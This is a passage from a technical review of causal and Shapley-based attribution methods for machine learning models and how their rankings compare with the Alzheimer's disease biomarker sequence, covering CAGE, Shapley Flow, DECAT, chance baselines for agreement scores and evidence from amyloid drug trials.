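Causal Shapley values avoid the jump. They also divide each score into a direct effect, from the input's own role in the model, and an indirect effect, from the changes it causes in other inputs. In the chain, the scores of A and T are entirely indirect, and N's score is entirely direct. *shapr* (2025) explains that users of the software specify a partial order for either method, but for causal values they must also state whether each group of unranked variables has a hidden common cause.

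Heskes and colleagues illustrate the methods with a model of bicycle rentals. On two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Using marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, using asymmetric values attributed them mostly to the season, and using causal values divided the credit between temperature and season. They prefer the causal values because people judge a temperature against what is normal for the time of year. This is an argument about plausibility, and they acknowledge that user studies still have to test it.

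Wang and colleagues object that, under causal values, a variable has to share credit with its own effects. This happens in the chain. Setting A to 1 raises the prediction by 0.504 whether or not the model includes N, but including N lowers A's causal value from 0.252 to 0.168. An analyst could therefore make a root cause look less important just by measuring more of the steps between it and the outcome.

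Shapley Flow avoids the sharing by giving credit to arrows instead of variables. In the chain, with a background patient whose values are all zero, the arrow from A to T gets 0.504, the arrow from T to N gets 0.63 and the arrow from N to the prediction gets 0.9. The noise terms are additional sources that contribute 0.126 at T and 0.270 at N, so the credit flowing into each variable equals the credit flowing out.

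The credits on the arrows crossing any cut between the sources and the prediction add up to 0.9. A cut next to the prediction gives the marginal values, and a cut next to the sources gives the asymmetric values. Shapley Flow therefore shows that these two methods describe different stages of the same process, so it is the most informative of the three when researchers have a complete graph.

Shapley Flow needs every arrow in the causal graph and an equation that predicts each variable from its causes. Wang and colleagues fitted these equations to data, so a hidden common cause could make an arrow look stronger than it is. They describe their graph for the mortality data as an oversimplification for illustration, and leave open whether the method can work with an incomplete graph. For most clinical questions, the evidence probably supports only a partial causal order.

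### Agreement that the method guarantees

In the table of six orders for the chain, whichever variable comes first gets the largest asymmetric value. So if researchers give the method the order A, T, N and A scores highest, they can't conclude from that score that the model has learned the root cause. If they had declared T or N the root cause and put it first, that variable would have scored highest instead.

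The ranking would also look right for a very different model, one that predicts $0.504A$ and does not use T or N. Its asymmetric values are 0.504 for A and 0 for both T and N, so A comes first again. Marginal values distinguish the two models because they give all the attribution to N in the first model and to A in the second.

This circularity affects any method that receives the causal order, including the one by Breuer and colleagues, which uses the order to explain a model's overall performance. The order raises the scores of the earliest causes when inputs carry overlapping information and lowers them when inputs are informative only in combination. Frye and colleagues say that variables placed first score at least as high as they would with ordinary conditional values. That was true in their census data, where placing age, sex, race and native country before eight other variables gave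 sex the largest score. It is false in the example with two binary inputs, where the score of the input placed first falls from 0.25 to 0. Disease markers in a causal chain carry overlapping information, so comparisons with a disease sequence are especially vulnerable to this circularity.

*Causal SHAP* (2025) builds the graph into the score more directly. It multiplies each input's contribution by a weight

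$$\gamma_i = \frac{|W_i|}{\sum_j |W_j|},$$

where $W_i$ is the input's total causal effect on the target according to a graph learned from data. An input with no path to the target gets zero automatically. In the kidney example, the correct graph has no path from insulin to the disease, so insulin would get zero however heavily the model relied on it. The attribution would agree perfectly with the graph and still be unfaithful to the model.

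The same problem can affect tests of accuracy. Wang and colleagues report that Shapley Flow estimated direct and indirect effects in linear models without error, while the other methods made errors. Wang and colleagues calculated the correct indirect effects from the same causal graph they gave Shapley Flow. The result therefore confirms that the algorithm calculates correctly, but it provides no evidence that the graph is right.

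Changing the supplied graph shows how much the attributions depend on it. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), which calls such a graph "a modeling input rather than an observed ground truth", found that the attributions for census data changed when a more detailed graph replaced a rough ordering. *Causal Integrated Gradients* removed, added or reversed 25%, 50% or 75% of the arrows in its gene network. Its scores fell when arrows were removed or reversed but held up when arrows were added. The paper reasonably concludes that the method's advantage doesn't come solely from having a perfect graph, but the drop shows that part of the original score did come from the graph.

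### What would count as independent evidence

One option is to derive the expected attributions from the graph and calculate the actual ones with a method that isn't given the graph. For marginal values, the chain predicts that A and T will get no credit when the model has an exact N, that T will get the credit when researchers retrain the model without N, and that A will get credit only when both N and T are missing. The actual attributions could contradict each of these predictions, so agreement would be informative.

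As with PLCγ and PIP3, these attributions can't establish the direction of the arrows. Suppose N causes both Y and T, and T causes A. With normally distributed noise, the data could be identical to those from the original chain, so the best predictor would still be $0.9N$ and every marginal and conditional value would be the same. The attributions can show that N lies between the other variables and the outcome, but not whether A is the start of the process or a late side effect.

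A trial in patients could show this. If the trial raised A by one unit and the original chain were correct, N would eventually rise by 0.56, and the unchanged model's average predictions on new measurements from the two arms would differ by 0.504. If A were a side effect, the difference would be zero. The trial would test the effect of A that both the causal and asymmetric values assume, without requiring researchers to give an attribution method the causal order.

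A method that uses the order can also be tested fairly if the order alone doesn't determine the result. Frye and colleagues simulated two sets of college admissions. In both, men and women tended to apply to different departments, and men were admitted more often. In one set, the departments explained the whole gap. In the other, men also benefited from referrals that the data did not record. Frye and colleagues placed department before gender in the calculation, so that gender would get credit only for what department left unexplained. Gender scored about zero in the fair data and clearly higher in the unfair data. The order was the same both times, so it can't have produced the difference.

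Real studies rarely have a matching dataset with a different mechanism, but researchers can always repeat the analysis with the causal order reversed or shuffled. If the attributions match each false order as closely as the accepted one, their agreement with the accepted order is not evidence for it.

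## Comparing attributions with the Alzheimer's biomarker sequence

Attributions can be compared fairly with a causal order if the order is well supported by evidence and the attribution method never receives it. Alzheimer's disease is a natural test case for multimodal models because different modalities measure its proposed stages. However, researchers still disagree about part of the sequence, and even if they agreed, the earliest stage wouldn't necessarily get the largest attribution.

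### The proposed sequence

In 2010, Clifford Jack and colleagues proposed a hypothetical model in which the markers of Alzheimer's disease become abnormal in a typical order. Amyloid, a protein fragment that forms plaques between nerve cells, builds up first. Changes in tau, a protein that forms tangles inside nerve cells, come next, followed by neurodegeneration (the loss of nerve cells and their connections) and finally cognitive decline. In 2013, they updated the model to allow for some tau to appear before amyloid, at levels too low for tests to detect, with amyloid later speeding up the spread of tau.

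A Chinese study published in 2024 supports the broad order. It followed people for about 20 years and compared 648 who were eventually diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease with 648 similar people who stayed cognitively normal. The last column shows how long before diagnosis the two groups began to differ.

| Stage | Usual measurements | Marker in the Chinese study | Years before diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
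| Amyloid | Amyloid PET, spinal fluid | Amyloid in spinal fluid | 18 |
| Tau | Tau PET, spinal fluid, blood | Phosphorylated tau in spinal fluid | 11 |
| Neurodegeneration | MRI, PET of glucose use | Volume of the hippocampus on MRI | 8 |
| Cognitive decline | Memory tests, interviews | Cognitive test scores | 6 |

The modalities don't match the stages one to one. Spinal fluid contains both amyloid and tau, and PET can measure any of the first three stages, depending on the tracer. A single attribution for spinal fluid can't be compared with the sequence, so the amyloid and tau results need separate attributions.

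### How good is the evidence for the order?

The Chinese study is a useful reference because it measured the same people repeatedly and most published models train on other data. A 2012 study examined 128 members of families with a rare inherited form of the disease. Amyloid in spinal fluid began to fall about 25 years before the expected onset of symptoms. Changes in tau and brain volume appeared about 15 years before onset, and memory problems about 10 years before. These families also provide causal evidence that amyloid can start the disease, since their mutations affect how the body produces it. The common form may begin differently.

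Event-based models estimate an order from people measured only once. They assume that each marker changes from normal to abnormal and that everyone follows the same sequence. If $s(i)$ is the $i$th marker to change, a person at stage $k$ has $k$ abnormal markers, and the likelihood of that person's measurements $x$ is

$$P(x \mid s) = \sum_{k=0}^{n} P(k) \prod_{i \le k} p(x_{s(i)} \mid \text{abnormal}) \prod_{i > k} p(x_{s(i)} \mid \text{normal}).$$

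The program searches for the sequence that makes everyone's measurements most likely. If many people have abnormal amyloid and normal memory, and few have the reverse, it places amyloid first.

The program could produce that result even if amyloid had no effect on memory. Suppose 40% of people have abnormal amyloid, 10% have poor memory, and the two are independent. Then 36% have only abnormal amyloid and 6% have only poor memory, so the program would still put amyloid first.

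A 2014 event-based study estimated the order in which 14 markers change, using data from 285 people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large North American study. Among people with abnormal amyloid or the risk gene APOE4, proteins in spinal fluid changed first, followed by the rate of brain shrinkage, cognitive scores and finally brain volume. The order was less clear in the wider group. Whether neurodegeneration appears before or after cognitive decline therefore depends on whether researchers measure the rate of brain shrinkage or brain volume. Many Alzheimer's models are also trained on ADNI data, so an order estimated from ADNI is not an independent reference for those models.

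The order of amyloid and tau is harder to settle. A 2011 autopsy study of 2,332 people aged 1 to 100 found early tau changes in many young brains, decades before plaques usually appear. These changes could be the start of Alzheimer's disease, or a common part of ageing that becomes dangerous only when amyloid is present. The 2013 model is closer to the second view.

The disease also varies between patients. *Parcel2Progression* (Venkatesh, Madarkar and Mopuri, 2026) cites cohort studies that found distinct patterns of brain shrinkage, including one that largely spares the hippocampus. A 2021 analysis of tau PET scans from 1,612 people identified four patterns of spread, each accounting for 18% to 33% of cases. These patterns concern where the damage occurs, so they don't contradict the order of the four stages, but they mean a low attribution for the hippocampus could be correct for some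 patients.

### A dispute about the definition

In 2024, an Alzheimer's Association workgroup published criteria that define the disease biologically. Under these criteria, an abnormal result on certain tests, such as an amyloid PET scan, is enough for a diagnosis, even in someone without symptoms. But the International Working Group, another group of specialists, recommended diagnosing the disease only when a person has both symptoms and supporting biomarkers. It recommended describing most people with abnormal biomarkers and normal cognition as at risk, because many of them will never develop dementia.

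This dispute is mainly about what to call the disease, so it changes the label a model predicts but not the order in which the markers become abnormal. Under the 2024 criteria, a model that uses amyloid PET to diagnose Alzheimer's disease receives part of the definition as an input, so a large attribution to amyloid is almost guaranteed. Most existing datasets use clinical diagnoses, which are based partly on cognitive scores, so attributions to those scores have the same problem.

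The 2024 criteria also treat phosphorylated tau in blood or spinal fluid as an early marker, alongside amyloid, and tau PET as a marker of a later stage, when tangles have spread. A causal graph with a single "tau" variable may therefore put one of these measurements in the wrong place.

### What the drug trials show about amyloid

Randomized trials can test whether amyloid affects decline, which we can't tell from its position in the sequence. Lecanemab and donanemab are antibodies that remove amyloid plaques. In a trial of 1,795 people with early symptoms, those who took lecanemab for 18 months declined 27% less on a clinical rating scale than those who took a placebo. In a similar trial of 1,736 people, donanemab slowed decline on the trial's main scale by 22% overall and by 35% among people with low or medium levels of tau.

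These results are good evidence that removing plaques slows decline somewhat in people who already have symptoms. The larger benefit at lower tau levels fits the idea that amyloid matters most early on. But most of the decline continued. Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification*, note that the modest benefit has been attributed partly to starting treatment after substantial damage has occurred. Alternatively, tau and other processes may continue largely without amyloid by this stage. The trial results are consistent with both explanations.

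The brain volume results also complicate the simple chain, because people on either drug lost more total brain volume than people on a placebo but declined more slowly. The extra loss may reflect the removal of plaques and fluid rather than the death of nerve cells. If so, an MRI-based model could misclassify successful treatment as worsening disease.

Evidence on earlier treatment is still weak. In a 2025 study of people with inherited mutations who took gantenerumab, another plaque-removing antibody, the 22 people treated longest had about half the expected risk of developing symptoms. The comparison was not randomized, and the estimate was also compatible with no effect.

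Under the procedure for disputed references, the safest order is therefore a partial one that leaves amyloid and tau unranked relative to each other. Both come before neurodegeneration, which usually comes before clear cognitive decline. Age and genes come before all of these. Researchers who want to test the stronger claim that amyloid precedes tau should score it separately.

### How CAGE uses the sequence

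Breuer and colleagues made a direct attempt to use this kind of order in attributions. Their method, CAGE, is based on SAGE, which divides a model's overall predictive performance among its inputs. For a set of known inputs $S$, CAGE uses the value function

$$v(S) = -E\bigl[L\bigl(E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)],\, Y\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $L$ is the prediction error. An input therefore gets a high score if setting it to the patient's value makes the predictions more accurate.

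CAGE fills in missing inputs one group at a time, in causal order. Suppose only a patient's amyloid level is known. CAGE first draws an age, sex, education level and APOE4 result from the whole population, because setting amyloid can't change its causes. It then draws tau and glucose metabolism from the values expected given that amyloid level and those background characteristics.

As with causal Shapley values, the user also has to state why the variables within a group are related. If they share a hidden cause, setting one doesn't affect the others, so CAGE draws each absent variable separately. If they influence one another, CAGE takes the group's known variables into account when drawing the absent ones. It averages the model's predictions over many such draws, measures how much each new input reduces the error, and repeats this for random patients and random orders of inputs.

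### The synthetic results don't match the method

Breuer and colleagues first tested CAGE on three artificial datasets, training a linear regression and a small neural network on each. In the first, three independent inputs had equal effects on the outcome, and CAGE agreed with SAGE. In the second, one input was an effect of the other two:

$$X_2 = X_1 + X_3 + e_2, \qquad Y = X_1 + 2X_2 + X_3 + e_Y.$$

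SAGE ranked $X_2$ first for the linear model, and CAGE ranked it last. Breuer and colleagues explain that $X_1$ and $X_3$ completely determine $X_2$, so it should get little or no credit. They connect this to their proof that CAGE assigns zero to any input with no causal effect on the outcome.

But $X_2$ does have a causal effect. Raising it by one unit raises $Y$ by two. It also has its own noise term, so the other inputs don't completely determine it. We can calculate the exact scores from the published equations, using squared error and variances of 1, 2 and 1 for $X_1$, $X_3$ and $e_2$:

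| Input | Absent inputs drawn independently | CAGE's definition | Causes always added first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| $X_2$ | 22 | 16 | 4 |
| $X_3$ | 6 | 10 | 18 |

Under CAGE's definition, $X_2$ should lose some credit but still rank first. It also ranks first if the published value of 2 for $X_3$ is a standard deviation instead of a variance. The reported ranking looks more like the one in the last column, which is for a different method. Sampling error is unlikely to cause such a large reversal, so the experiment probably differed from its description.

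For the neural network, CAGE reduced the score of $X_2$, but not to zero. Breuer and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network could use only some of the causal information. But according to the calculation above, CAGE should give a reduced score for any model that has learned the equation.

The third dataset combined a causal chain with an independent input. For the neural network, the root cause, $X_1$, received only a small score, which Breuer and colleagues found surprising because $X_1$ affects two other inputs. The published equations again predict a similar result, with exact scores of about 2.9 for $X_1$ and 7.5 for $X_4$, which $X_1$ affects and which has a strong direct effect on the outcome.

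### CAGE on 1,500 Alzheimer's records

The real-data test used 1,500 ADNI records. A neural network and a random forest predicted whether a person had Alzheimer's disease from seven inputs, with accuracies of 85% and 88%. Breuer and colleagues took the causal order from a published graph:

1. Age, education, sex and APOE4.
2. Amyloid.
3. Glucose metabolism and phosphorylated tau.

CAGE and SAGE gave similar results. The scores of tau and glucose metabolism fell somewhat more than the others under CAGE, as expected for variables late in the order, but importance did not concentrate on the root causes. The choice of model also mattered a little, since education and APOE4 ranked higher for the random forest than for the neural network.

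Breuer and colleagues suggest two main reasons for the lack of concentration. The first is that complex models learn only statistical correlations and may not use the causal structure. This explanation isn't convincing, because linear regression also learns only correlations, yet they reported large differences between CAGE and SAGE for linear models. CAGE gets the causal structure from the graph the user supplies, so the model doesn't need to learn it.

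The second reason, that a partial order leaves out causal information, is more plausible. Breuer and colleagues assumed hidden common causes within the first and third groups, so CAGE ignored any effect of tau on glucose metabolism and could move credit only between groups.

They also mention that the causal effects may be weak, which could explain much of the result. Suppose a cause and its effect have a correlation of $r$, and an accurate linear model uses only the effect. With squared error, the cause's share under CAGE is $r^2/2$. The cause gets 24.5% of the credit at a correlation of 0.7, but only 4.5% at 0.3. If age and genes have only modest effects on amyloid, CAGE and SAGE should give similar results.

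The result therefore isn't evidence against the biomarker sequence or against CAGE. It also isn't evidence for the sequence, because CAGE received the order as an input. Breuer and colleagues say that the published graph draws on observational analyses of ADNI, so the order isn't fully independent of the data. The order also places phosphorylated tau after amyloid, which is disputed. Running CAGE again with tau and amyloid in the same group, and then with the whole order reversed, would show how much the supplied order matters.

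Breuer and colleagues conclude that CAGE's explanations are more faithful than SAGE's, but they didn't test this by changing the models' inputs. CAGE can assign importance to a root cause that the model doesn't use, so its scores are better understood as reflecting both the model's behavior and the assumptions in the graph.

### Other claims of agreement with known pathology

Some studies compare their explanations with what is known about Alzheimer's disease but don't use a causal method. Qiu, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal deep learning for Alzheimer's disease dementia assessment*, trained a model on brain scans, demographics, medical history, cognitive tests and functional assessments. The model scored 0.945 at distinguishing people with normal cognition from those with any impairment, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.773 at distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from other dementias.

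They then compared the model's output with the damage that pathologists had graded after death in 110 people from three cohorts. They report that the disease patterns the model detected closely matched the lesions found at autopsy. They measured this agreement against autopsy grades that didn't come from the model's inputs, which makes it the strongest comparison of the three studies discussed here. But because an autopsy shows the damage present at death, it can support the claim that a model responds to diseased regions, but not that it has learned which change came first.

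Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues built NITROGEN, a model that works with incomplete records. They trained it on 7,858 ADNI scans, along with age, sex, education, APOE4 and spinal-fluid results, and tested it on two other cohorts without retraining. It received no cognitive scores. They measured permutation importance for NITROGEN and six other models by shuffling one input at a time.

Four inputs were among the 30 most important for all seven models in all three cohorts: age, APOE4, and cortical thickness in one area of each temporal pole (the front of the temporal lobe). Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues describe the prominence of temporal regions as consistent with the known spread of the disease. They measured consistency across models and cohorts, but described the agreement with pathology without measuring it.

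The absence of amyloid and tau from these four inputs is uninformative because spinal-fluid results were missing from 70.1% of the ADNI records and from all records in the other two cohorts. Shuffling an empty column changes nothing, so amyloid and tau could not have ranked as important in all three cohorts. Hippocampal volume, a classic marker of Alzheimer's disease, could not appear either, because the MRI inputs were measurements of cortical thickness.

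The consistency across 21 combinations of model and cohort is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because all seven models were trained on ADNI and could share its quirks. A follow-up test did confirm that the temporal pole carries information. With one temporal pole measurement and the non-imaging inputs, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.80 on ADNI, compared with 0.90 to 0.92 with all inputs. With the temporal pole alone, most models gave everyone the same diagnosis.

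Parcel2Progression uses only MRI, so it covers one stage of the sequence. It divides each scan into 69 regions, learns a weight for each region, and combines scans from several visits. On ADNI, it distinguished Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 89%, and predicted which people with mild cognitive impairment would progress to dementia with a balanced accuracy of 78%.

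Venkatesh and colleagues say that the highlighted regions in patients show "strong coherence with established Alzheimer's literature", but they didn't score this agreement against an independent reference. They did measure how well the weights located planted damage, using 10,000 artificial scans with 16 simple regions each. Half of the scans had strong changes in a few regions, and the highest-weighted regions consistently included a damaged one. This test is useful, but real shrinkage is subtler and more widespread. The test also used single scans, so it doesn't show whether the model correctly identifies how damage spreads over time.

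### Inputs that help define the diagnosis

Cognitive scores are a problem for diagnostic models because doctors use them to make the diagnosis. The clearest example is the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR), which is based on an interview about memory and daily life. In the ADNI data reported by Qiu and colleagues, every cognitively normal participant had a CDR of 0, and the average for people with mild cognitive impairment was 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.04. A model could separate these groups almost perfectly using the CDR alone, without learning anything about the biology of the disease.

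A high attribution to the CDR in such a model would be faithful and would show that the model had recovered the rule used to label the patients. It wouldn't show that cognition matters more than amyloid in the disease, and it could hide how the model would use the biological measurements if it had to rely on them.

Models can diagnose Alzheimer's disease accurately without cognitive scores. Without them, NITROGEN and the models it was compared with still scored between 0.913 and 0.935 when separating Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition in ADNI. NITROGEN's most important input was then APOE4, followed by the thickness of the temporal poles. Nobody in that study trained the same model with and without cognitive scores, so the results don't show exactly how removing them changes the ranking.

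Otapo and colleagues use different rules for different predictions. Their model has separate branches, and each branch has a list of prohibited inputs:

| Prediction | Cognitive and functional tests | Current clinical stage | CDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis today | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Progression within three years | Allowed | Allowed for ADNI | Prohibited |

The reasoning is that today's test scores may help define today's diagnosis, but a doctor making a forecast would already know them. The CDR is prohibited throughout because it defines the labels in one of the training cohorts.

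They also checked whether information from later visits affected earlier inputs or predictions. For 60 randomly chosen people per trained model, they deleted later visits and confirmed that the inputs calculated for earlier visits stayed the same. For 40 people, they checked that the model's earlier predictions stayed the same too. They kept each person's visits together, so nobody appeared in both the training and validation data.

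With these controls, the model scored 0.935 for diagnosis and 0.884 for progression in data from 2,649 people. The diagnosis score fell to 0.763 in a separate cohort, so avoiding circular inputs doesn't ensure a model works equally well elsewhere. In a separate comparison, removing the remaining clinical inputs, which included biological measurements and demographics, lowered the diagnosis score by 0.272, so those inputs evidently contained much of the information needed for diagnosis.

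This approach is better than removing cognitive scores from every model, because the scores are legitimate evidence about the future. They still have an advantage in forecasts, though, because progression to dementia usually means that cognition and daily functioning have fallen past a clinical threshold. Someone whose memory is already close to that threshold needs only a small decline to cross it. A high attribution to memory may therefore partly measure how close the patient is to diagnosis rather than how fast the disease is advancing.

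### What a match or mismatch would mean

The sequence implies different attributions for a diagnostic model and a forecasting model. Suppose 90% of people with dementia and 30% of cognitively normal older people have abnormal amyloid, while 80% and 10% have clear brain shrinkage. Amyloid alone then gives a balanced accuracy of 80%, and shrinkage alone gives 85%. Shrinkage is the better diagnostic sign because it comes later, so fewer cognitively normal people have it.

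The usefulness of each marker also depends on how far ahead the model has to predict. In the Chinese study, amyloid already differed between the groups 15 years before diagnosis, but tau, hippocampal volume and cognitive scores did not. Seven years before diagnosis, the first three differed and cognitive scores still did not. The sequence therefore suggests roughly the following:

| Task | Inputs likely to have large attributions |
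|---|---|
| Diagnose dementia today, using all inputs | Cognitive scores, partly by definition |
| Diagnose dementia today without cognitive scores | Brain shrinkage and glucose metabolism |
| Predict dementia within two or three years in people with mild impairment | Cognitive scores, brain shrinkage and tau, with amyloid helping to identify Alzheimer's disease as the cause |
| Predict dementia more than ten years ahead in people with normal cognition | Age, genes and amyloid, with tau more useful closer to diagnosis |

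These expectations apply when the model is accurate, every stage is measured well, and the attribution method isn't given the causal order. Overlapping inputs or missing data can change them.

A low attribution to amyloid in a diagnostic model is therefore consistent with the sequence, because later signs may distinguish the patients better. A very high attribution to amyloid would be more surprising if the diagnosis was clinical, but unsurprising if doctors had used amyloid to make it. In either case, the ranking is little evidence of what started the disease.

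A model that predicts decline far in advance provides a better test. Its attributions would fit the sequence if it relied on amyloid in people with normal cognition, then shifted towards tau, brain shrinkage and memory as diagnosis approached. If amyloid had no attribution even in predictions made 15 years ahead, despite good measurements, either the model had not learned a useful signal or the sequence might not hold for those people.

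Even this match would support only the order in which the markers become informative. Amyloid could predict decline because it causes decline, or because an earlier process causes both. The drug trials are better evidence of which is true, since they changed amyloid in patients and measured the effect on decline.

The memory clinic's three-year model ranked the memory test first, the scan second and the spinal-fluid test third. This reverses the biological order, but it is roughly what we would expect from the sequence in patients who already have symptoms. In Kamalov's masking tests, restoring an amyloid PET result still changed many three-year predictions, so the early markers can also matter at this stage. The clinic could group its patients by level of impairment and check whether the spinal-fluid test has more influence on predictions for those whose memory is still normal.

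## Scoring agreement and finding the cause of a mismatch

The memory clinic's ranking roughly fits the biomarker sequence, but three modalities have only six possible orders, so a random ranking would match one time in six. To judge how strongly a match supports the ranking, researchers need an agreement score and the score expected by chance.

Without a score, almost any pattern can look like agreement. *EigenGradCAM with AugSmooth* (2026) describes heat maps that are diffuse in people without impairment and concentrated on the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex in people with mild or moderate impairment. The paper says this mirrors the Braak stages, which describe how tau tangles spread through the brain. But the tangles start around the entorhinal cortex and spread outward, so the damaged area grows, whereas the highlighted area shrinks. A scoring rule written in advance would have had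 to specify whether a growing or a shrinking highlighted area counted as a match.

### Choosing a score

The right score depends on whether the reference specifies a region, a set of features or an order.

For a region, such as a planted mark or a lesion, researchers can measure the share of the attribution that falls inside it, or the overlap between the highlighted and correct areas. Both depend on the region's size. An evenly spread map puts 5% of its attribution on a lesion that covers 5% of the scan, so a share of 40% would be eight times the chance level. If the lesion covered 40% of the scan, the same share would be no better than chance.

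For a set of features, such as the genes known to affect a disease, the natural score is precision among the top features, which is the fraction of top features that belong to the set. The chance level is the set's share of all candidates. If 50 of 1,000 genes affect the disease, a random top 20 contains one of them on average, and four or more about 1.5% of the time. Park and colleagues found published support for 57 of 60 features, but this result is hard to interpret because they didn't report what share of all candidates has such support.

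For an order, the most useful score is pairwise agreement:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{ranked pairs that appear in the expected order}}{\text{pairs that the reference ranks}}.$$

A random order scores one half on average. The score suits disputed references because it leaves out any pair the reference does not rank. The expected order is the one derived for the attributions, not the causal order itself.

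### Short orders give weak tests

Four modalities have 24 possible orders and six pairs. One order gets every pair right, and three get exactly one pair wrong, by swapping two neighbours. The table also includes a reference that leaves the first two modalities unranked, as one might do with amyloid and tau, and one with seven features in ordered groups of four, one and two, the grouping used for the seven Alzheimer's inputs in the CAGE study.

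| Reference | Pairs ranked | Random orders with no pair wrong | Random orders with at most one pair wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four modalities, all ranked | 6 | 1 of 24 (4.2%) | 4 of 24 (16.7%) |
| Four modalities, first two unranked | 5 | 2 of 24 (8.3%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Seven features in groups of four, one and two | 14 | 48 of 5,040 (1.0%) | 144 of 5,040 (2.9%) |

The 48 comes from the 24 ways to arrange the first group and the two ways to arrange the last.

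Five correct pairs out of six is weak evidence of agreement, because a random order does at least that well one time in six. If researchers tried four independent analyses and reported the best, the probability of reaching at least five pairs by chance would be about 52%. With the first two modalities unranked, even a perfect match would not meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Seven features give a stronger test, although a random order still gets at least 12 of the 14 pairs right about 7% of the time.

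A short ranking can still be useful as one of several predictions. For example, researchers might also use the reference to predict which modality will gain credit when they retrain the model without the scan, or how the ranking will change in patients with milder symptoms.

### Features and patients are not independent trials

The results for different pairs, features and patients are connected, so they are not separate tests. If amyloid moves from fifth place to first in the seven-feature order, that one change puts four pairs in the wrong order. Measurements from the same patients also share errors. If one hospital has both sicker patients and a different scanner, many brain regions could appear important for the same reason.

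Suppose a brain map has 20 regions arranged in a circle, and the reference names five neighbouring regions. An attribution method that picked five regions at random would find at least four of them about 0.5% of the time. But if the method always highlighted a block of five neighbours, a randomly placed block would find at least four 15% of the time, because three of the 20 possible positions overlap the reference that much. The chance level should therefore be calculated in a way that preserves how features cluster, for example by moving the whole block rather than shuffling the regions separately.

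Adding patients doesn't show whether a feature ranking would recur elsewhere. If a model relies heavily on the memory test, that test may rank first for 190 of 200 patients, but all 190 matches come from one model that learned one rule, so they show only that the ranking is consistent within that model. Researchers also need more models and, ideally, separate groups of patients.

### Random rankings, blank maps and untrained models

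Random rankings show what score to expect from chance, but a method can beat them without describing the model. Two other baselines help detect this. Scoring a blank map, which gives every pixel zero, shows whether a method can score well by highlighting nothing. Applying the method to a copy of the model with random weights shows whether the agreement depends on anything the model learned.

The comparison with an untrained model matters because, as Kamalov notes, earlier research found that attribution methods can produce plausible maps that don't depend on the model or the data. The hippocampus lies next to a fluid-filled space that appears as a sharp edge on a scan, so a method that merely follows edges could highlight the hippocampus in both the trained and untrained models. Researchers can also train a copy on real scans with shuffled diagnoses, which leaves no real relationship between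 the two for it to learn.

*Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained an image classifier to give a chosen wrong answer when an image contained a particular patch, such as calling any picture with a smiley face a bullfrog. It then ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images with patches and measured the average difference between each map and the patch's true location. Most methods almost never did better on this measure than a blank map, and only occlusion frequently did.

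This result is partly due to the scoring method. The patch covered 8.2% of the image, so a blank map had an average error of 0.082 per pixel. A map that assigned 1 to every pixel in the patch and 0.1 to every other pixel would show the patch clearly, but its error would be 0.092, worse than the blank map's. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a map can be informative without beating the blank one. They also point out that the blank map is a weak baseline, since a map that highlighted only one correct pixel would beat it.

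In a later version of the paper, they scored each map by its correlation with the patch's location instead. A blank map has no correlation to calculate, so they compared the methods with an edge detector. Occlusion was now the only method that consistently beat the edge detector, whereas most methods had usually beaten it under the original score. Occlusion's advantage held under both scores, but the other methods' results depended on which was used, so it's worth reporting more than one score.

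### A framework that uses shuffled data

Before computing attributions, researchers can use the same idea to test what a multimodal model has learned. *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues, 2026) presents DECAT, a framework for cancer models that use tissue slides and RNA measurements. DECAT examines the model's learned representations, which are the lists of numbers the model computes from each slide or RNA sample. It classifies the predictive signal in each modality as shared with the other modality, specific to that modality, spurious or absent, and returns "indeterminate" when the evidence is too weak.

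DECAT calculates five metrics and compares each with its values on shuffled data. Shuffling which slide belongs to which RNA sample shows how much the modalities would agree by chance. Shuffling the outcomes shows how accurate the predictions would be by chance, and shuffling patients between cohorts shows how stable they would be. If the predictions are less stable than chance would explain, DECAT labels the signal spurious, even if it appears in both modalities.

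Steiner and colleagues tested DECAT on simulated data and on data from 8,979 cancer patients. In the simulations, DECAT correctly identified the absence of signal 94% to 97% of the time, but its other results depended on the model. For models that mix shared and modality-specific information in one representation per modality, DECAT detected shared signals 95% to 98% of the time but never identified a modality-specific one. It also reported a shared signal where there was none in 10% to 22% of simulated cases and 83% to 84% of cases in the cancer data. The cancer-data figure is less certain because some of the test outcomes came from the models' own representations.

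False claims became more common with more data. For one such model, the rate rose from near zero with 50 patients to 22% with 1,000, because a larger sample made it easier to detect a signal but not to tell where it came from. In the simulations, the rate was near zero for models that store shared and modality-specific information separately. For one type of these models, however, DECAT returned "indeterminate" in 51% to 69% of real cases.

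DECAT also detected confounding that was not apparent from ordinary accuracy. A slide-based model seemed to predict well whether a tumour had many mutations, but its score (where 0.5 is again chance) fell by 0.24 when Steiner and colleagues compared only patients with the same type of cancer. Much of its original accuracy came from recognising the cancer type. DECAT flagged the model as unstable without being given the cancer types. However, it can detect a confounder only if the cohorts differ in a way that involves it. In simulations where they did not, the detection rate fell to 4% to 5%.

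DECAT can help researchers interpret attributions, though it doesn't test them. Steiner and colleagues say that a shared signal doesn't prove a shared biological mechanism. If a slide model highlights tissue associated with many mutations, researchers should check whether the agreement holds within each cancer type before treating it as evidence about mutations.

### Why one accurate model isn't enough

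Two models can be equally accurate and rely on different inputs, so a match or mismatch may be specific to the model researchers happened to train. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, demonstrate this with an equation in which two of four inputs have symmetrical roles. They trained five neural networks of the same design. The networks' typical errors, 0.47 to 0.62, were small compared with the outcome's standard deviation of 4.91.

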